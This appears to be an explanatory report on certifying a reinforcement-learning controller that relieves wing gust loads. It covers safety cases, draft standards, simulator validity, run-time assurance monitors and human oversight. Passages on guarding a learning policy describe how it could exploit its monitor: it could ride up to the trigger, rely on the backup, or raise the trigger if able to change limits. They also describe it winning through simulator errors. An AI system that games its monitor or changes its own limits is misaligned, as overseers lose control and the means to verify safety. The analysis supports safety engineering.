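|---|---|
| Scope | The policy moves only the ailerons, and the assessment covers both its loss and its malfunction |
| Safety requirements | Keeping bending and twisting below stated limits is enough to protect the wing |
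| Data | The simulated gusts, loads and faults represent those in the declared domain |
| Learning | Training explored large aileron movements as well as small ones, and the choice among runs was fair |
| Verification | The chosen policy meets the limits in scenarios that played no part in training |
| Deployment | The policy behaves the same way on the flight computer, with real sensors and actuators |

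The stages cover much the same ground as the W-shaped process, and their main advantage is that a weak link is easier to see. Imrie and colleagues tried AMLAS-RL on the simulated wheeled vehicle that met its targets from random starting positions but missed them when it started near an obstacle. In a list of objectives, the random trials might appear as a completed test. In a safety case, they support the claim that the starting positions represent real use, and a reviewer who knows the vehicle might ask how often it will start near an obstacle. Because AMLAS-RL is iterative, the engineers can then return to the scenarios and train again.

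The vehicle is a modest demonstration of the method because its targets were far looser than those for an aircraft. The method's value for a flight control system would depend on whether reviewers find the missing claims, since the applicant writes the argument and has every reason to find it convincing. A safety case for the freighter could seem convincing without ever mentioning twisting. Regulators would need people who understand both wings and reinforcement learning, and an applicant cannot supply them.

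### The joint standard and the FAA's objection

The committee's draft standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983, also follows the W shape. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its sequence of work as requirements, data, model design, validation, verification and implementation. The existing standards for software and hardware stay unchanged, and the new document fills the gap between them and the system-level standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that its first official release was scheduled for mid-2026 and warned that the drafts could still change. That edition leaves out levels A and B, so it would not cover the light wing's gust policy.

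Both agencies sit in on the work, and each has reservations. EASA's main concern was whether the standard would be ready in time for its AI rules. It also wanted the document to keep covering air traffic management as well as aircraft and to reflect a wide range of industry experience. The FAA has a more fundamental objection, that the draft emphasises development processes at the expense of evaluating the deployed model. In meetings with industry, it described six engineering characteristics that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. It expects each applicant to turn these into requirements for its own system and then show that the deployed system meets them.

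The table sets out the six for the supervised bending estimator and for the gust policy.

| Characteristic | What it measures | Bending estimator | Gust policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data | Compare estimated with measured bending | There is no expected aileron command to compare with |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the declared domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Run the network on both | Run the policy on both, in simulation |
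| Expected error | The statistical error when the model is in use | Average error on new flights | Needs a substitute, such as how often the wing exceeds a limit |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | For example, 95% of estimates fall within 4% | Applies to the resulting load, not to the command |
| Sensitivity | The change in output after a small change in input | Disturb one reading and compare estimates | Must include the wing's response to the changed command |
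| Data completeness | How well the modelling data cover the valid inputs | Sample combinations of speed, weight and fuel | Must also cover sequences of 600 remembered readings |

Testing the finished product has a clear advantage for a policy trained by reward, because the tests do not depend on how the maker trained it. An authority could therefore, in principle, assess a gust policy without writing new rules for simulators and exploration. The tests would also separate the seven good policies from the three bad ones in the example of ten training runs.

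But the FAA evidently had supervised models in mind. This is clearest for precision, where the "expected output" comes from the labels. Without labels, the maker could compare the policy with a trusted reference, such as a slower controller that has a full model of the wing. However, this would penalise the policy wherever it improved on the reference, and it was presumably trained to improve on existing controllers.

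The definition of behaviour causes a subtler problem because it counts any output within the declared domain as intended. Policy B overloaded the wing in twist during a gust that was well within the design rules, so its aileron command counts as intended. This hardly matters for a supervised model, because a bad output inside the domain would differ from its label and count against precision. The gust policy has no labels, so only a written requirement about twisting would reveal the mistake. An applicant could repair the definition by calling behaviour intended when it meets the requirements, but the definition would then depend on those requirements being complete, as it does under learning assurance.

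In a feedback loop, sensitivity also depends on how errors carry over from one cycle to the next. Suppose a small sensor error changes the first aileron command by 0.1°. The wing then moves slightly differently, which changes the next readings. At 20 cycles a second, a difference that grows by 2% each cycle will more than triple in three seconds, while one that shrinks by 2% each cycle will fall to less than a third of its original size. Two policies could be equally sensitive to a single input even though only one lets the error grow, so the maker has to measure the policy and the wing together.

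Testers of the finished product must also choose which conditions to test. Structural coverage no longer helps with that choice, but training records can. If only 0.5% of the simulated gusts involved heavy pallets and nearly empty wing tanks, testers should devote much more than 0.5% of their effort to that combination. An assessor who received only the finished policy would have no reason to choose it. The case for process evidence seems strongest here, since a training log is a good guide to where a policy is likely to be weak, even though it is a poor guarantee of safety.

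EASA and the FAA differ less in practice than the argument suggests. EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment and focuses on the fixed model, for which it requires generalisation bounds and robustness tests. The FAA evaluated Collins's altitude network using a paper that described the training data and procedure as well as the test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without a common process, manufacturers would have to certify the same system twice, and they hope that both authorities will accept the new standard as they accepted DO-178C. Their employers would benefit from that, as would regulators with few specialists. For the gust policy, the more urgent gap is that both the standard's data steps and the FAA's characteristics assume there is a set of right answers.

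### When simulated flights can earn credit

Both approaches depend on a simulator, because the gust policy learns in one and its maker would run most of the tests in one. The simulator used for testing needs to be more trustworthy. A training simulator can be rough if independent tests then examine the policy thoroughly, because those tests should expose any poor policy it produces. Only flight would expose errors in the test simulator. EASA proposes a similar rule for AI-based tools that approved organisations use. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs, but if a safety-related activity relies on them unchecked, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

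Aviation already has a way to replace flight tests with simulation. In September 2026 the European standards body EUROCAE published *ED-342*, guidance on using simulators to show that vertical take-off and landing aircraft handle acceptably. A pilot flies the simulator, and the results replace some or all of the flight tests, with the aim of reducing risk, cost and time, particularly for failures, rough air and flight outside the normal envelope. *ED-342* covers tests in which a pilot judges how the aircraft handles, and the pilot has no incentive to find a manoeuvre that works only because the simulator is wrong.

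Training in effect searches for such manoeuvres, because it keeps whatever scores well. In the earlier example, policy A moved the ailerons 12° and held bending to 80% of its limit, while policy B moved them 20° and held it to 65%. Those results fit a simulator in which each extra degree reduces bending by 1.875 percentage points. Suppose that on the real wing the airflow separates from the aileron beyond 15°, and further movement has no effect. Policy B would then hold bending to only 74.4% and score −94.4 instead of −85, which is worse than policy A's −92. Training would therefore have chosen policy B because of the simulator's error.

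Ordinary validation could easily miss this. If the maker had compared the simulator with flights on which a conventional controller never moved the ailerons more than 12°, the two would have agreed perfectly. Engineers therefore have to show that the simulator is accurate in the conditions that the trained policy creates, which they cannot know until they have trained it. Retraining can move the policy into conditions where nobody has checked the simulator, even if the simulator has not changed.

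The maker also has to allow for the simulator's measured error in the safety claim. Suppose that in 50 flight-test gusts the simulator underestimates peak bending by an average of 3% of the structural limit, with a standard deviation of 2%. If the errors follow a bell curve, an allowance of 9% covers all but about one gust in 740. A simulated result would then pass only if bending stayed below 91% of the limit. However, fifty gusts are too few to show much about the largest errors, and test pilots will not deliberately fly into gusts that bend the structure close to its limit. For those gusts, which matter most, the maker has to argue from physics that the error does not grow.

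Real data can improve a simulator, but its predictions may still be wrong for a new policy. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes BluebirdDT, a simulated copy of the London Area Control Centre that draws on more than 20 million recorded flights. The Alan Turing Institute, the air navigation provider NATS and the University of Exeter use it both to train and to evaluate agents that direct aircraft. The recordings show how traffic responded to human controllers. If a trained agent gives unusual instructions, the simulator has to predict the responses from few recorded examples, and evaluating the agent in the same simulator would repeat any errors in those predictions.

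Simulation can differ greatly from flight even when engineers know what happened. In one reconstruction of the X-15-3 accident, the simulated aircraft never came out of its spin, although the real one did. The Delft team has run its gust controller only in simulation, so no comparison with flight is possible yet.

Using a second, more detailed simulator for verification helps if its errors differ from the first's. Two simulators that take their aileron data from the same wind-tunnel test would both miss the separation at 15°. A flight test for that error would be fairly cheap because the crew would not have to find a severe gust. They could move both ailerons through the full 20° in calm air at moderate speed and compare the measured change in bending with the simulator's prediction.

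## Limiting a learned policy with an independent monitor

Some engineers prefer to leave the learned policy untrusted and use *run-time assurance* to prevent it from doing harm. They add a monitor, a simpler function built and tested by conventional methods, that takes control from the policy before the aircraft reaches a safety limit. Training records and test results, by contrast, are meant to show that the policy itself behaves safely. The monitor works like the shields that some researchers use in training, but it is a separately approved part of the aircraft.

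The approach is most attractive for a policy that keeps learning. Every freighter would carry the same monitor however many versions of the gust policy the fleet produced, and the maker would need approval for the monitor only once. The FAA expects safety assurance for a system that learns in operation to be built into either the operating environment or the learning process. A monitor is probably the most developed way to build it into the operating environment.

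### What each part has to prove

The main standard is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written by ASTM International's committee on unmanned aircraft. It covers any "complex function", meaning a component that has not been through accepted aviation design assurance, and lists machine learning as one example. ASTM's term for the backup is "recovery function".

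The safety argument depends on several parts, and the maker has to support a separate claim for each.

| Part | On the freighter | Claim the maker must support |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted function | The gust policy | It issues unsafe commands no more often than the safety assessment assumes |
| Input manager | Checks strain and acceleration readings against each other | Bad data cannot reach the monitor or the backup undetected |
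| Monitor | Compares wing bending with a trigger threshold | It detects every approach to the limit in time |
| Switch | Passes on either the policy's command or the backup's | Exactly one source controls the ailerons, and changing over does not jolt the wing |
| Backup | A simple rule that raises the ailerons as bending increases | It can keep the wing within its limits from any state in which it takes over |
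| Limits | The bending limit and the trigger threshold inside it | Staying within them is enough to protect the wing |

The system has failed if the wing passes the outer limit, even when the policy caused the problem. If the wing passes only the trigger threshold, the backup takes over. It may bring the wing back inside the threshold and return control to the policy, or hold the wing safely between the two boundaries for the rest of the gust.

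The system protects the aircraft only in conditions where both a monitor and a backup work. ASTM writes this as

*D*(RTA) = (*D*(RF₁) ∪ *D*(RF₂) ∪ …) ∩ (*D*(M₁) ∪ *D*(M₂) ∪ …)

Here each *D*(RF) is the set of conditions that one backup can handle, and each *D*(M) is the set in which one monitor can detect trouble. Suppose the freighter's monitor works from 200 to 350 knots, one backup from 200 to 280, and another from 270 to 330. The system then covers 200 to 330 knots, and the designer must ensure that nobody uses it outside that range.

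The first edition of ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The 2021 edition, which ASTM lists as active, may also apply to aspects of crewed aircraft, though the committee wrote it with unmanned ones in mind. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include an FAA engineer and a Boeing engineer, explained the reasons for the revision. FAA participation does not imply FAA acceptance, so the freighter's maker would still have to agree with the agency on how far F3269 could serve as a means of compliance for a part 25 aircraft.

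The standard offers run-time assurance as an alternative or addition to conventional design assurance. Run-time assurance still requires rigorous development, because the hazard from a policy failure sets the assurance level for the input manager, monitor, switch and backup. On the light wing, all four would probably need level A. ASTM also advises designers not to use run-time assurance to compensate for a poorly designed complex function.

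### Choosing when to switch

Suppose the freighter's backup raises the ailerons by 0.2° for every percentage point of the bending limit that the wing is using. Its engineers cap the movement at 15° to avoid twisting the outer wing too far. The backup reaches the cap when bending is at 75% of the limit and cannot respond to any further rise in bending.

A sharp gust increases bending by 40 percentage points per second, and the monitor, switch and actuators together take 0.2 seconds to act. Bending therefore rises another 8 points after the monitor triggers. For the backup to take effect before 75%, the trigger has to be at 67% or lower.

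*Learning When to Act* (2026) uses the same principle. Its reinforcement learning policy chooses both a command and how long to hold it, and a conventional feedback controller serves as the backup. Before each command takes effect, the software estimates where the safety-critical quantity *q* will be at the end of the holding time τ:

predicted *q* = *q* + τ × (rate of change) + ½τ² × (acceleration)

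If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the backup replaces the policy's command and uses the shortest allowed holding time. The threshold is below the point where the backup would run out of control authority. If bending on the freighter is at 60% and rising steadily at 40 points per second, holding a command for 0.1 seconds gives a prediction of 64%, which passes, but holding it for 0.25 seconds gives 70%, so the backup takes over.

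These margins depend on the physical aircraft. If worn actuators add another 0.1 seconds, the backup takes effect at 79% instead of 75%. If the gust is also twice as steep, it takes effect at 91%. ASTM requires designers to quantify every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery, but someone has to keep those figures correct in service.

Lowering the trigger protects against late switching but causes more unnecessary interventions. Policy A from the earlier comparison kept the wing within all its limits, but bending reached 80%, so a trigger at 67% would override it. A trigger above 80% would not override policy A, but the backup would then take effect at 88% or later, well past the point where the backup runs out of authority.

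Policy B overloaded the outer wing in twist but held bending to 65%, so a monitor that measures only bending would let this damaging policy continue while interrupting the harmless one.

Sensor noise can also cause unneeded interventions. If the monitor checks the wing 20 times a second and noise triggers it falsely once in 10 million checks, an aircraft would have one false intervention about every 139 flight hours. ASTM recommends setting an acceptable false alarm rate and preventing rapid switching back and forth, but does not require either.

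Handing control back to a policy with memory is particularly difficult. During an intervention, the policy's record of recent flight fills with the wing's responses to the backup's commands. If its training included no such records, its first commands after the handover could be poor, so the maker would have to test many handovers.

Blending can make these transitions gentler. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use a number λ between 0 and 1 that rises as the aircraft approaches the edge of its safe region:

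command = (1 − λ) × desired command + λ × backup command

If the policy commands 5° of aileron and the backup commands 13°, a λ of 0.25 gives 7°. At λ = 1 the backup has full control. The software finds the edge of the safe region by repeatedly predicting what would happen if the backup took over now. The current state is safe if the aircraft would stay within its limits throughout the prediction and end in a state where the backup can hold it indefinitely. This kind of filter kept the X-62A, a modified F-16, within its limits while a human pilot deliberately tried to break them.

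### Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) probably has the best-known service record of any system of this kind. Fast-jet pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness under high acceleration, become disoriented or concentrated on a target for too long. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

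The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It waits until the last moment because the U.S. Air Force wants it to activate only when a collision would otherwise occur. The pilot can override it.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s since late 2014. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory, another of its developers, counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved. The two counts may date from different times.

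This is strong evidence that a fixed monitor can take control of a fast aircraft and prevent deaths, but weaker evidence about how often such a system fails. Even if pilots needed it only on those 12 occasions, 12 successes in 12 attempts would be statistically consistent with a failure rate of about one in five. AFRL claims the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground. The remaining 2% would be one failure in 50, which is far too many for the light-winged freighter.

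Auto GCAS also guards pilots, not learned policies. ASTM's appendix on ground collision avoidance treats the pilot as the unassured function. The difference matters because a pilot has no wish to fly as close as possible to the point where Auto GCAS activates. A pilot may also help with the recovery, as one student did when he regained consciousness during the pull-up and pulled harder. And a blackout is usually unrelated to the accuracy of the terrain map, so the pilot and the monitor are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

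The F-16 also has an advantage over a gust controller, because climbing is nearly always a safe response to approaching ground and a short, fixed manoeuvre is enough. The backup on the freighter with the strong wing could be just as simple, since it would only have to hold the ailerons still. The light wing's backup would have to be a conventional gust controller, approved to level A, that could protect the wing on its own.

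Relying on a conventional controller as the fallback removes much of the reason for using reinforcement learning on the light wing. If that controller can handle every gust, the learned policy can reduce wear or smooth the ride, but it adds no protection. If the controller cannot, no monitor can make the policy safe in the gusts that only the policy can handle.

### When one fault defeats both

The numerical case for run-time assurance depends on the policy and the monitor failing independently. Suppose the gust policy issues an unsafe command, meaning one that would break the wing's limits if nothing intervened, once in every 10,000 flight hours. That is 10⁻⁴ per hour. Suppose the monitor misses one unsafe command in 1,000, and the backup always works when called on. If the failures are independent, the rate of unsafe commands that get through is

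10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

This meets the target for a hazardous failure condition. Now suppose that 1% of the unsafe commands have a cause that also defeats the monitor. The monitor misses all of those and one in 1,000 of the rest:

10⁻⁴ × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The rate is now 11 times higher. Over the fleet's 18 million flight hours, the policies would issue 1,800 unsafe commands. Eighteen would get past the monitor because of a shared cause, and about two more because the monitor failed independently.

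| Assumption | Unsafe commands that get through, per hour | Over 18 million fleet hours |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 |
| 1% share a cause | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 19.8 |
| 1% share a cause, but the monitor otherwise misses only one in a million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 18.0 |
| 1% share a cause, and better training then removes 90% of the other unsafe commands | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 18.2 |
| Only 0.1% share a cause | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 |

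When most joint failures of the policy and the monitor come from shared causes, making the monitor a thousand times better or the policy much better hardly helps. Reducing the shared causes helps most.

The strain sensor that reads 20% low is an example of a shared cause. It makes the policy move the ailerons too little, and it makes the monitor trigger at a reading of 67% when the true figure is 84%. Bending has passed 90% by the time the backup takes effect, and if the backup uses the same sensor, it also commands too little aileron. On the light wing, this design would be unacceptable however improbable the sensor fault, because no single failure may produce a catastrophic condition.

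After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, politicians asked why the fleet did not yet have Auto GCAS. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor in Taiwan, made a similar point when he warned against blaming the crash on the system's absence. Auto GCAS relies on data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed. According to the Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026), the air force said a computer failure could have caused the crash, but the manufacturer was still decoding the flight data recorder in May.

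Engineers can reduce shared causes of failure by giving the policy and its monitor separate sensors, power supplies and computers. ASTM allows a system to have several monitors that use different methods and inputs, and requires the input manager to check that its data are physically consistent. A strain reading that falls while the accelerometers show the wing still bending upward would fail this check.

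A monitor on separate hardware can still share the policy's design mistakes. If the engineers who wrote the reward and those who set the monitor's limits both overlooked twisting, neither the policy's training nor the monitor will guard against commands that overload the wing in twist. The same can happen if both teams rely on a simulator that models the ailerons incorrectly beyond 15°.

The share of common causes is also very hard to measure. For a catastrophic condition on the light wing, with unsafe commands at 10⁻⁴ per hour, the monitor could let through no more than about one in 100,000. Showing by test that shared causes are this rare would take roughly 300,000 unsafe commands without a shared failure, and that many would take 3 billion flight hours to occur in service. Engineers could generate unsafe commands in a simulator, but this would test only the shared causes included in the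 simulation.

### Guarding a policy that learns

Researchers have tested monitors with reinforcement learning policies mostly in simulation. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* trained a policy to fly a simulated F-16 in AeroBench, a detailed model of the aircraft. A statistical monitor checked the flight against formal rules about how the aircraft should behave over time, and a shield corrected the policy's commands. The study reports that this preserved mission performance while giving probabilistic safety.

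The monitor's guarantee comes from conformal prediction, which uses errors in earlier runs to set a margin for new ones. The standard method needs at least 999 calibration runs to set a margin that fails at most once in 1,000 predictions, and almost a billion runs for one that fails at most once in a billion. It therefore seems more useful for warnings, or for functions with modest safety targets, than for the light wing.

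*Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* also tested its combination of learned policy, conventional controller and safety filter in simulated manoeuvres. The combined system overshot and oscillated less than either the learned policy or the conventional controller alone. However, the researchers used a simplified actuator model and tuned the safety limits by trial and error.

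*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes taking a reinforcement learning controller for spacecraft pointing from simulation to a test in orbit. A "watchdog" monitors the inside of the neural network for signs that its performance is about to degrade, and a second layer of protection, run-time assurance, enforces hard limits whatever the network does. Pointing errors can reduce a spacecraft's power or interrupt its communications, but these risks are easier to manage than those of moving it to a new position.

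Flying a policy with a monitor may not test the monitor, because a policy that behaves well gives it nothing to correct. A test of the monitor needs deliberate faults or commands that would break a limit, such as those the X-62A's pilot supplied. It should also use the policy's own commands, because the policy's mistakes may follow patterns that no pilot would think to try.

One such pattern is operating close to the boundary. In *Learning When to Act*, the policy seeks the best performance within the safe set, while the monitor provides the safety. If training includes the monitor and the reward doesn't penalize interventions, the gust policy could learn to let bending rise to the trigger in every strong gust and rely on the backup. The assumption of one unsafe command in 10,000 hours would then be wrong. If the policy issued one unsafe command an hour, a monitor that misses one in 1,000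 would let through 10⁻³ per hour, 10,000 times the earlier figure.

The maker can reduce the policy's reward for each intervention during training and set the policy's limits some distance inside the monitor's. It can also count interventions in service and withdraw the policy if they occur more often than the safety assessment assumed. If the policy learns in flight, the intervention rate may change from month to month. A cautious assessor would then give the policy no credit and require the monitor and backup to meet the safety target even if the policy constantly issued unsafe commands.

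### Hazards outside the monitor's limits

A monitor can enforce a limit only if somebody has written it down and the aircraft can measure or estimate the quantity involved. Adding a twist sensor would let the monitor catch policy B. Other hazards are harder to express as limits. Metal fatigue builds up over thousands of flights, each within limits, so a monitor that checks the wing's state at each instant would not detect it.

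*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) deals with a case where the limits are partly implicit. Test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour they do not yet fully know, and whether a manoeuvre will end safely depends on uncertain parameters and on experience that is hard to put into rules. The researchers calibrated a statistical monitor on many simulated flights, so that it can warn the pilot without evaluating an explicit safety rule during the flight. This allows a monitor to cover a wider range of hazards, but it then depends on simulated data much as a learned policy does, and so loses some of the simplicity that made a separate monitor easier to trust.

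Monitoring the learner directly has a similar problem. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor for an image classifier that keeps learning and is meant to track aircraft on the decks of Navy ships. Nobody labels the images during operation, so the system cannot measure its own accuracy. The monitor instead uses indirect signs, such as how much a new image differs from the training images. In tests on rotated images of digits, accuracy fell from 100% on slightly unfamiliar rotations to 22% on very unfamiliar ones, and the signs were correlated with accuracy. Retraining helped when the images changed slowly, but not when they changed quickly.

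The gust policy is easier to monitor in this respect because sensors can measure the bending the monitor is meant to prevent. It makes sense to monitor the wing wherever possible and to treat signs of trouble inside the network as an additional warning.

### Who owns the limits

Under F3269, the designer must define the bounds and the threshold that triggers the backup. ASTM defines the designer as the person or organisation responsible for designing, developing or integrating the run-time assurance system. Bounds may change during flight, for example with airspeed, but the designer must determine during design how they will change.

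On the freighter, that organisation is the manufacturer. Its structural and safety engineers should own the limits, not the team that trains the policy. Tightening a limit always reduces the policy's performance, so the training team has a reason to prefer loose limits. The engineers should derive the limits from the strength of the wing and the capability of the backup. Limits tuned by trial would give an authority little to examine, though such tuning is acceptable in a simulation study.

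The authority should approve the limits as part of the aircraft's design, together with the assumptions behind them, such as the 0.2-second delay. The policy and its learning process should not be able to change the limits. Otherwise, a policy that learned in flight could improve its score by raising the trigger.

Changes made by airlines and repair organisations can invalidate the monitor's limits. An airline that fits slower actuators uses up the margin between the trigger and the point where the backup runs out of control authority. An approved repair that leaves one wing at 88% of its design stiffness may change how fast bending builds up and how effective the ailerons are. Neither company can judge the effect on the monitor unless the manufacturer has told it which delays and stiffnesses the limits assume. The maintenance and repair instructions should therefore state those figures and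 require consultation with the manufacturer before anyone goes outside them.

ASTM says the architecture has the benefit of making updates easier, because a company could revise the untrusted function after certification with little change to the approval. This is reasonable if the new policy leaves the limits, the backup and the assumed rate of interventions unchanged. But a retrained gust policy that moves the ailerons sooner and harder might bend the wing faster than 40 points per second, and an unchanged monitor with a 67% trigger would then act too late.

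## Keeping people in authority

A monitor enforces limits that engineers set in advance. Pilots' associations also want a person to have final authority during the flight, and European and American regulators differ on how involved a person must be.

### What the pilots' associations ask for

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) told Halldale that human operators "must remain the sole decision-making authority". It cautioned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority where safety is at stake. In *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, the association argues that automation often fails in new or ambiguous situations, where pilots can step in. It adds that international, European and American rules already make the pilot in command the final authority, and warns that pilots who leave routine flying to automation may lose the skills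 they need in an emergency.

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) takes the same position. ECA and IFALPA's *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* asks that an AI system only offer options, with its confidence in each and an explanation of how it selected them. The pilot would choose one or none, and start any action. One reason is that if a pilot and an AI system share a decision, it may be unclear who is liable, and pilots may then act to shift the blame instead of choosing the best outcome.

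Taken literally, this would rule out the gust policy, which issues 20 commands a second and so would have to offer the crew 1,200 choices a minute. The associations' demand that pilots and engineers be able to trace an AI system's reasoning would rule out almost any neural network in a safety function. The FAA accepts that nothing beyond a network's inputs and outputs can explain its internal dynamics.

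IFALPA's *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025) is easier to apply to the freighter because it covers systems that move control surfaces or change thrust. IFALPA accepts that such systems act automatically, but says pilots should always know a system's status and be able to undo an automatic reconfiguration immediately and disengage a malfunctioning system completely. Taking over should require no exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

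The freighter with the strong wing could meet these conditions with a status light and an off switch. The freighter with the light wing depends on the policy, so an off switch would be a hazard unless it handed control to the backup controller.

IFALPA also wants new systems of this kind installed only to address proven safety issues. Neither freighter's policy would qualify, since one saves wear and the other saves weight. The condition seems too strict, because the reason for installing a system does not determine how dangerous it is.

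Pilots' associations have an interest in keeping pilots employed, while manufacturers have a commercial interest in needing fewer of them. Ambrosi (2024), president of a union of more than 78,000 American and Canadian pilots, wrote against manufacturers' plans to reduce the number of pilots on the flight deck. Other aviation workers have doubts too. According to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*, about two-thirds of respondents to an EASA survey rejected at least one proposed use. This is weak evidence of broad opposition, since the figure would include someone who accepted every use but one.

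### EASA's levels of authority

EASA grades AI systems by how much authority people give them. The definitions below follow the June 2026 draft as described in *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, and the examples are invented.

| Level | Division of authority | Example on a freighter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorting strain recordings |
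| 1A | AI sharpens what a person perceives | Highlighting rough air on a display |
| 1B | AI helps a person choose | Suggesting a smoother altitude |
| 2A | AI acts automatically towards the person's goal, and the person can override it | Flying a detour that the captain requested |
| 2B | AI and the person pursue a shared goal and share awareness of the situation | Replanning a route with the captain as a storm moves |
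| 3A | AI has full authority, and a distant person steps in when alerted | Flying with no crew and a supervisor on the ground |
| 3B | AI has full authority and no person is involved | Flying with no crew and no supervisor |

The gust policy does not fit the scale neatly. The captain can switch the whole function off, which suggests Level 2. But Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* describes Level 2 as letting a person intervene in every decision, and nobody can intervene in individual aileron commands. For those commands, the policy operates at something like Level 3B. Flight control computers have long made fast corrections without pilot approval, so this is less radical than it sounds, but an applicant and EASA would have to agree on which level applies.

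The choice of level could greatly affect when a system can be approved. EASA's first proposed rules cover only Levels 1 and 2. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035 and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050.

### Remote and delegated oversight

EASA's draft proposes two forms of supervision for Level 3. Under *remote oversight*, a person away from the aircraft intervenes when the system raises an alert. Under *delegated oversight*, an independent "operational oversight system", designed to imitate an attentive human supervisor, monitors the system. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes both as ways to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

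Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.

Remote oversight fits this wording if the supervisor has enough time and information. Suppose one person supervises 20 crewless freighters, and each raises a false alert every 139 flight hours. The supervisor would see about one alert every seven hours, nearly all of them false, and might then respond slowly to a real one. Real alerts may also arrive together, because one storm front can reach several aircraft within minutes.

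Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with Article 14, since software is not a natural person. The idea appears to be that people decide beforehand what a good supervisor would watch for and when to step in, and the oversight system applies those decisions on every flight. For example, a team might specify that the freighter must divert if its gust policy reaches full aileron travel three times in ten minutes.

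EASA has a legal argument for this approach, because aviation rules need only take Article 14 into account. Guillaume Soudain, an EASA software expert, told Aviation Week that no level fully escapes human oversight, because full oversight of the design phase is mandatory throughout. But design oversight does not cover the system while it is in use. Delegated oversight seems closest to the purpose of Article 14 if named people also review the fleet's records and can ground the fleet, although nobody would be supervising individual flights.

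An automated overseer that imitates a human supervisor would also lack much of what makes the human useful. A conventional system can check only what somebody thought to list, so it misses the same things a monitor does, whereas a person may notice an unfamiliar vibration or an odd smell. If designers used machine learning to give the overseer some of this flexibility, somebody would have to show that the overseer was safe too.

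Article 14 may also require too little of human overseers. *Exploring article 14 of the EU AI proposal* (2022) examined the draft article in the context of public services such as police departments, and criticised it for putting little emphasis on overseers' responsibilities. A freight company could have the same problem if it employed a remote supervisor without specifying which alerts that person must act on.

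### The FAA's rule against personification

The FAA's principle is to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". When a machine takes over a person's task, responsibility moves from the operator to the system's designer, who must state which responsibilities remain with people and which requirements the system has to meet. The FAA also worries that pilots who think of software as a colleague will expect it to fail like one. Unlike a tired copilot, who gets slower, a network may perform perfectly until it meets an unfamiliar gust and then command full aileron.

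EASA (2024), by contrast, presented Level 2 as "human-AI teaming" when it announced its previous concept paper. In practice the two agencies may ask for similar evidence, since EASA also assesses the system's design and the pilot's ability to override it. The wording still matters to a crew after an accident, because a lawyer could more easily argue that a captain described as the policy's "teammate" shared the blame for a wrong aileron command.

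The pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA are closer to the FAA than their general hostility to AI authority suggests, because they want AI systems to have no more authority or liability than any ordinary aircraft system. They differ from the FAA over who is responsible when people cannot control the result. The associations hold that ultimate responsibility lies with human operators, and that those who are accountable must keep a matching degree of control, understanding and authority. By the second principle, a captain who cannot influence a command lasting a fraction of a second should not answer for it, and the designer should, as the FAA's rule implies. The captain would remain responsible for decisions she can make, such as slowing down in rough air or refusing an aircraft with a known fault.

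### How much time a pilot has

EASA tells other authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests they ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. In a gust, a person has too little time to respond before the gust peaks. Section 25.341 of the US airworthiness standards requires designers to consider gusts that build to full strength over distances of 30 to 350 feet. At 350 knots an aircraft covers about 590 feet a second, so these gusts peak between 0.05 and 0.6 seconds after the aircraft enters them.

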